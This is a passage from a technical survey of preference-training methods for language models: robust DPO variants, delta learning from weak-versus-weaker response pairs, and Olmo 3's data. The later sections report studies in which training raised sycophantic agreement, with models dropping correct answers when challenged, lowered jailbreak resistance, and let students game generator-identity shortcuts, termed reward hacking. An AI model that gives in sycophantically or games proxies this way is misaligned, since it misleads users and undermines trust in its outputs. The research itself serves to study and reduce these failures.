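loss = (reward model's score gap − implicit reward gap)²

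Like IPO, this loss has a finite target, but the target differs from pair to pair. If the reward model scores the chosen response 0.2 higher than the rejected one, the target gap is 0.2. If it scores the rejected response 1 higher, the target gap is −1, reversing the label's preference. The reward model can score all the pairs once, before training, so the policy still doesn't have to generate any text.

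A single reward model may have learned the annotators' bias. Fisch and colleagues therefore also use several reward models that fit the data reasonably well, and train the policy to do well under the least favourable of them. In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as earlier offline methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. The method needs at least one of the reward models to be close to the preferences that matter. If every annotator favoured long answers, all the reward models might learn the same bias.

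Kim and colleagues instead keep the annotators' preferences but assume that they may be somewhat wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts with an estimate q of the probability that one response is better, for example from asking a judge model several times. It then trains on the least favourable probability in the range

q ± √( ρ · q · (1 − q) )

where a larger ρ allows for more error. With ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 55% becomes a range from 39% to 71%. The range includes 50%, so the loss is lowest when the policy has no preference between the responses. An estimate of 95% could be as low as 88%, which reduces the best implicit reward gap from 2.9 to 2.0. But if q is 0% or 100%, as with a single ordinary label, the range has no width and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. It therefore offers no protection when an annotator is certain and wrong.

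To test the method, Kim and colleagues took preference probabilities for UltraFeedback from a reward model and mixed them with their opposites. They trained Phi-3-mini on the result and measured how often GPT-4o mini picked the trained model's responses over the dataset's chosen ones. DrDPO is an earlier robust method.

| Method | No reversal | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
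| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

Reversing 30% of the preferences clearly hurt DPO, which lost 7.6 points. DPO-PRO did worse than DPO at that level and better only at 60%, when the training data favoured the wrong response more often than the right one. Any method that learns less from the data has an advantage then. These results don't support Kim and colleagues' claim that DPO-PRO is consistently more robust.

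The results were better in the intended application, a mobile health programme for mothers run by the nonprofit ARMMAN. Its health workers can call only a limited number of mothers each week. In the simulated version, a language model turns an instruction such as "prioritise young mothers with low incomes" into a formula for allocating 210 calls among 2,100 mothers. A judge model compared the outcomes of each pair of formulas ten times, which gave the estimates of q.

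All four settings of DPO-PRO beat DPO when scored with human-written formulas, by 1% to 6% without added noise and by 1% to 3% with 30% of the preferences reversed. Results were more mixed when a judge model did the scoring. Reversing preferences also raised DPO's score on the human-written formulas, from 5,465 to 5,707. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added noise kept the model from fitting errors that were in the judge's preferences even before any were reversed.

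## Weak responses that improve a stronger model

Developers usually filter weak responses out of preference data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argued that a model can learn even from pairs in which neither response is better than its own output, provided the chosen response is usually better than the rejected one. They call this difference in quality the "delta".

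The hypothesis is that SFT on the chosen responses should harm the model or at best leave it unchanged, while training on the comparison between chosen and rejected responses should improve it.

### Learning from a difference

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models rated below 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a cutoff just below the rating of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and left older models such as Vicuna-33B. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either DPO on the pairs or SFT on the chosen responses. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

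| Model | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The harm from SFT is clearer than the benefit of DPO. The larger model gained only 0.6 points from DPO, and Geng and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and β. Also, a Chatbot Arena rating reflects a model's average performance, so some chosen responses may have been better than Llama's own.

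Another experiment ruled out that possibility. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the larger model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but they fall in the order the hypothesis predicts. Since the larger model wrote every chosen response, the gain must have come from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

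### From three headings to eighty-one

Geng and colleagues also tested a property they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. They then trained the model on responses with fixed numbers of headings and counted again.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings after training |
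|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, but training it to prefer three headings to two increased that number almost fourteenfold. Pairs with the preference reversed, or with equal numbers of headings, did not have this effect, so the direction of the preference caused the increase.

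Training increased the use of headings so much that the model turned nearly every word into one, which makes the result a failure for readers. The pairs favoured more headings but contained no example of too many, so nothing in them limited the increase.

The same could happen with length, confidence or politeness, where a small increase may improve responses but a large one may make them worse. SFT can also overshoot, since training on responses with nine headings produced responses with an average of 24.6.

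### Matching the Tülu 3 recipe with two small models

A larger test used the recipe for Tülu 3, which relied on strong models both to write responses and to score them. Its developers collected responses to about 271,000 prompts from models that included Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. GPT-4o scored the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one. The developers then trained Tülu 3's SFT model on these pairs with DPO.

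Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but replaced all the responses. One small model generated every chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family generated every rejected one. This setup used no judge, which saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees, and generating the responses took about 6% of the original compute.

The experiments used a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. β is much larger in this version than in standard DPO, typically 5 or 10. If both responses are 500 tokens long, a β of 5 applied to the per-token average is equivalent to a β of 0.01 applied to the total log-ratio.

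The next table gives averages on 11 benchmarks for the model that wrote the chosen responses and for the eight-billion-parameter student after training.

| Training data | Writer of the chosen responses | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several models | 63.0 |

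The best small pair performed about as well as the original data. Nearly all of its 0.4-point lead came from AlpacaEval 2, and average scores on the other ten benchmarks were practically equal. A similar test on OLMo-2-7B's SFT model gave 55.0 with the small Qwen pair and 54.8 with the model's original preference data.

The responses in the best dataset were weak only in a limited sense. Qwen 2.5 3B had about the same average score as the student but beat it on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 against the student's 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 therefore doesn't show that a model can learn from weaker responses.

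Pairing chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B with rejected responses from the 0.5B model is a better test. The 1.5B model scored below the student on nine benchmarks, and the student improved on eight of them. For example, the student's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.0% to 79.8%, although the 1.5B model reached only 66.2%. These gains were smaller than those from the 3B model, but they fit the hypothesis well.

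Geng and colleagues found pairs in which the larger Qwen model worked through a problem step by step while the smaller one gave only an answer. These pairs suggest one way weak responses could improve a stronger model. The stronger model could learn from them to work step by step, and apply its own greater knowledge when it does.

The labels, which always rated the larger model's response as better, did not have to be perfect. GPT-4o agreed with them on 80.5% of the pairs, and replacing them with GPT-4o's own labels slightly lowered the average, to 62.9.

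### How good the chosen response has to be

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to separate the size of the gap from the quality of the chosen response. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen response. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5, and the gap for each dataset was the difference between the two models' average scores.

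The student's performance rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit this pattern. Its chosen responses averaged 4.44, compared with 3.98 for Qwen 2.5 3B's, but both datasets had gaps above 0.55, where further widening made little difference.

The quality of the chosen response mattered mainly when the model that wrote it was much weaker than the student. Chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave a smaller gain than the gap between them and the rejected responses would predict. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the student, using a still better model added little. SFT, by contrast, improved the student only when the responses came from a stronger model, and the gains kept growing as that model got better.

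Geng and colleagues compared the best dataset for each model that generated chosen responses. This favoured larger models, because the 72B model could be paired with six smaller models and the 1.5B model with only one. The lack of further improvement above the threshold is therefore more convincing, but the evidence below the threshold is weaker because it comes from a single dataset.

Two datasets made the student worse than before training. In both, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the chosen responses and a 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. The student's probabilities for both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. Google DeepMind similarly failed to improve a policy with pairs written entirely by a much stronger one.

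### Reconciling this with the importance of chosen quality

Pan and colleagues concluded from their tiers of responses that the quality of the chosen response matters most. This seems to contradict Geng and colleagues. The starting model cannot explain the disagreement, since both groups started from the SFT version of Tülu 3.

The ranges of quality in the two studies may explain part of the difference in results. Even the lowest tier of chosen responses doubled the model's win rate in the tier experiment, so a wide gap helped there too. Most of the datasets may also have had gaps so wide that changing the rejected response made little difference, as on the plateau Geng and colleagues found. Some tiers of chosen responses may have been below the student's own level, where both accounts imply that better ones help. These explanations can't be checked directly, because one group measured quality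 with GPT-4o's five-point scale and the other with a reward model's unbounded scores.

The two studies also measured success differently. Pan and colleagues found a much larger effect on AlpacaEval 2 than on MMLU or GSM8K. Geng and colleagues averaged scores over 11 benchmarks, most of them with fixed correct answers, so a large effect on one chat benchmark would be less visible in their average.

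The tier experiment still differs in that its win rate kept rising between the two highest tiers, with no sign of a threshold. The two sets of results would be compatible if higher-quality chosen responses kept making answers sound better to a judge after they had stopped improving knowledge and reasoning, but neither group tested this.

### Why two weak teachers can point in the right direction

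Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each example is a list of random numbers x, and a classifier is a direction θ in the same space. It answers "yes" when x · θ is positive. If θ* is the correct classifier, the accuracy of any other depends only on its angle to θ*:

accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

A classifier with 80% accuracy is therefore 36° away from θ*, one with 70% accuracy is 54° away, and one with 60% accuracy is 72° away.

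Suppose the student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. For every example, the better teacher provides the chosen label and the worse one the rejected label. When they agree, the example has no effect. Averaged over all examples, training moves the student in the direction

θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the better teacher and θ_r the worse one, both with length one. Each teacher consists of a useful part along θ* and an error at right angles to it. The useful parts have lengths cos 54° = 0.59 and cos 72° = 0.31. Their difference is 0.28, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student.

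The teachers' errors also enter the update. Training helps at first if

(a_c − a_r) · (1 − a_0²) > a_0 · (e_0 · e_Δ)

Here a_c, a_r and a_0 are the useful parts of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, when all three have length one. The student's error is e_0, and e_Δ is the better teacher's error minus the worse teacher's. The right-hand side is large when the better teacher shares the student's mistakes much more than the worse one does. For randomly chosen teachers it is usually close to zero, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

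However, the improvement can be tiny. If all three errors are exactly at right angles, moving the student by 0.075 times θ_c − θ_r raises its accuracy from 80.0% to about 80.2%. Moving the student by 0.2 times the difference lowers its accuracy to 79.8%, and moving it by the full difference lowers its accuracy to 71%. The teachers' errors build up as training continues, so the proof requires training to stop early.

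The proof also leaves out DPO's gradient weight and assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. But language models learn from much of the same text and often share habits. If the larger generator has more of a bad habit than the smaller one, the difference between them points towards the habit.

### How Olmo 3 used the idea

The Allen Institute for AI applied delta learning in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe two main versions. Think reasons at length before answering, while Instruct answers directly. The developers trained both with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For Instruct, they also added multi-turn conversations and adjusted response lengths in the data to encourage concise answers.

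Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give the composition of the preference data for the 7B Instruct model:

- 125,000 delta-learning pairs, with every chosen response from Qwen3-32B and every rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B
- 125,000 judged pairs, for which GPT-4.1 compared responses from a pool of 23 open models
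- 10,000 pairs of longer conversations

This use of delta learning kept the cheap labels and the wide gap, but its chosen responses were strong. Qwen3-32B, which wrote them, scored 79.4% on short MMLU answers, compared with 56.3% for Olmo 3 7B after SFT. Olmo 3 is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn from responses worse than its own.

Ettinger and colleagues report that each stage improved Think, and that the preference pairs extended its reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve. For Instruct, Blank and colleagues compared further SFT with DPO, using the same responses. SFT on the chosen responses raised the 7B model's MMLU score from 56.3% to 58.0%, and DPO raised it to 57.5%. Imitating these responses did no harm, as expected when they come from a stronger model. Much of both gains may come from better formatting, because 1.9% of the original model's answers contained no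 recognisable choice, compared with 0% after further SFT and 0.3% after DPO.

### When all the pairs come from two generators

When the same two models generate every pair, the student can also learn to tell chosen responses from rejected ones by recognising which model wrote them, without learning which response is better. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) showed how any difference in the generators' habits creates this shortcut.

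Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a fraction p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction p_r. If bullet points have nothing to do with quality, they should not help to predict the label. But a classifier that looks only for bullet points has an accuracy of

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses bullet points 80% of the time, and the model that writes the rejected ones uses them 30% of the time. A rule that prefers bullet points, and guesses when both responses or neither has them, picks the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change this. In a mixed pool, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. If it wrote each equally often, the rule's accuracy would fall to 50%. A mixed pool does not remove a habit that better models generally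 share, such as writing longer answers.

Curci and colleagues tested the effect with prompts from the preference data for OLMo-2-1B. The original dataset had responses from many models, ranked by a judge. The researchers replaced all of these with responses from a single pair of models, and did this for five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Gemma 2 families. They also built a dataset from nine models without a judge, using benchmark scores to decide which model should write the chosen response. The table gives the change in average benchmark score after DPO.

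| Student | Many models and a judge | Average of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| OLMo-2-1B (SFT) | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |

The single pairs did much worse than the judged mixture on four of the five students. Two other students, tested with only one pair, also did worse with it than with the mixture. The mixture's advantage combines the effects of more generators and a judge. Adding generators without a judge recovered between a sixth and two-fifths of the difference on three students and none on Mistral. Much of that recovery came from IFEval, one of the benchmarks used to rank the nine generators.

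The data contained obvious shortcuts. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the judged dataset. The OLMo-2 pairs had no such length bias, but formatting still indicated which model wrote each response. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features separated chosen from rejected responses with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

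During training, the students also separated the single-generator pairs about 27 percentage points more accurately than the judged ones, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking. The higher accuracy and poor benchmark results together make shortcuts a plausible explanation, but the accuracy alone would not prove it, because a consistent difference in quality is also easier to learn than a judge's noisy choices. Curci and colleagues did not test this directly by removing the formatting differences and training again.

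Training on single pairs was also unstable. Higher learning rates often damaged the students, so Curci and colleagues searched lower rates for much of this data. Some of the near-zero changes may therefore mean that the students learned very little.

These results are hard to reconcile with the match to Tülu 3. In the closest comparison, OLMo-2's 7B SFT model gained 5.0 points from a single pair of generators, while the 1B version lost 0.14 on average. But the two groups used different prompts, benchmarks and student sizes, and Curci and colleagues did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that had worked best. Delta learning can work with a single pair of generators, but the choice of pair and student seems to matter more than the original experiments suggested.

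### Neutral pairs that made a model give in

Any habit that differs between the two generators can pass to the student, including harmful ones. Geng and colleagues saw an early sign of this in their safety tests. Their best dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, lowered the student's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1% to 74.7%. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1%. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B model was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, so the preferred responses came from the less resistant model. This can't be the only cause, because Llama 3.2 3B was harder to jailbreak than the 1B model, yet that pair also lowered the student's resistance, to 82.0%.

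Blank and colleagues studied a different habit, sycophantic agreement, in more detail. They measured it as giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions that every model in their study answered correctly. After each answer, the user challenged it with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that then changed from right to wrong. Six further messages named a particular wrong answer.

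| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | No answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% | 98.2% |

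The model gave in more than twice as often after DPO, and the delta-learning pairs raised the rate more than the judged pairs did. This holds only for challenges that named no alternative answer. When the user named a wrong answer, the model gave in almost every time even before DPO. Six of the 11 ordinary challenges also told the model to correct itself, try again or admit its mistake, so some of the increase may reflect greater obedience to instructions.

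The pairs themselves looked harmless. Only 4% came from conversations with several turns, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of which contained sycophantic agreement. A judge model rated 5.9% of chosen responses as agreeing with the user's views, against 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false belief, it was the chosen one in 10.6% of cases, so the dataset favoured correcting users over flattering them.

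Blank and colleagues attribute the increase to the difference between the models that generated the responses. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to only 0.6%. DPO rewards whatever is more typical of the chosen responses than of the rejected ones, so it can move the student towards Qwen3-32B's general behaviour, including behaviour that appears in none of the pairs. Six other preference losses, including IPO and SimPO, raised the rate to between 32% and 45%. SFT on the chosen responses raised it by less than half as much as DPO did.

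To test this explanation, they trained students on responses from other pairs of Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama 3 models. The log ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well, with an R² of 0.76. But this relationship depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, which was almost never sycophantic and so produced extreme ratios. Without the six pairs that include it, the R² calculated from the published rates is only about 0.18.

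Some individual pairs also contradict the prediction. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, at 5.3% against 6.7%. Preferring the 14B model's responses should have made the student less sycophantic, but its rate rose from 12.5% to 24.5%. Preferring the 4B model's responses lowered it to 6.6%. The student may be learning something else that distinguishes larger models from smaller ones, such as a readiness to revise an answer, which appears as sycophancy in this test. Generator size can't explain everything either, because with OLMo-2 the student became more sycophantic when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses.

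Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the pairs most closely linked to the change in behaviour, but removing up to 60,000 of them barely affected the rate. The effect grew steadily with the amount of delta-learning data, from 14.3% with 10,000 random pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. The effect therefore seems to come from a slight tendency across many pairs, which inspecting pairs one at a time would miss.

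Changing the generators worked better. Tülu 3's judged data lowered its model's sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but took the chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend using generators with similar levels of sycophancy, or a judge that selects from a large pool. However, Olmo 3's judged pairs still raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%, so using a pool does not guarantee a lower rate.
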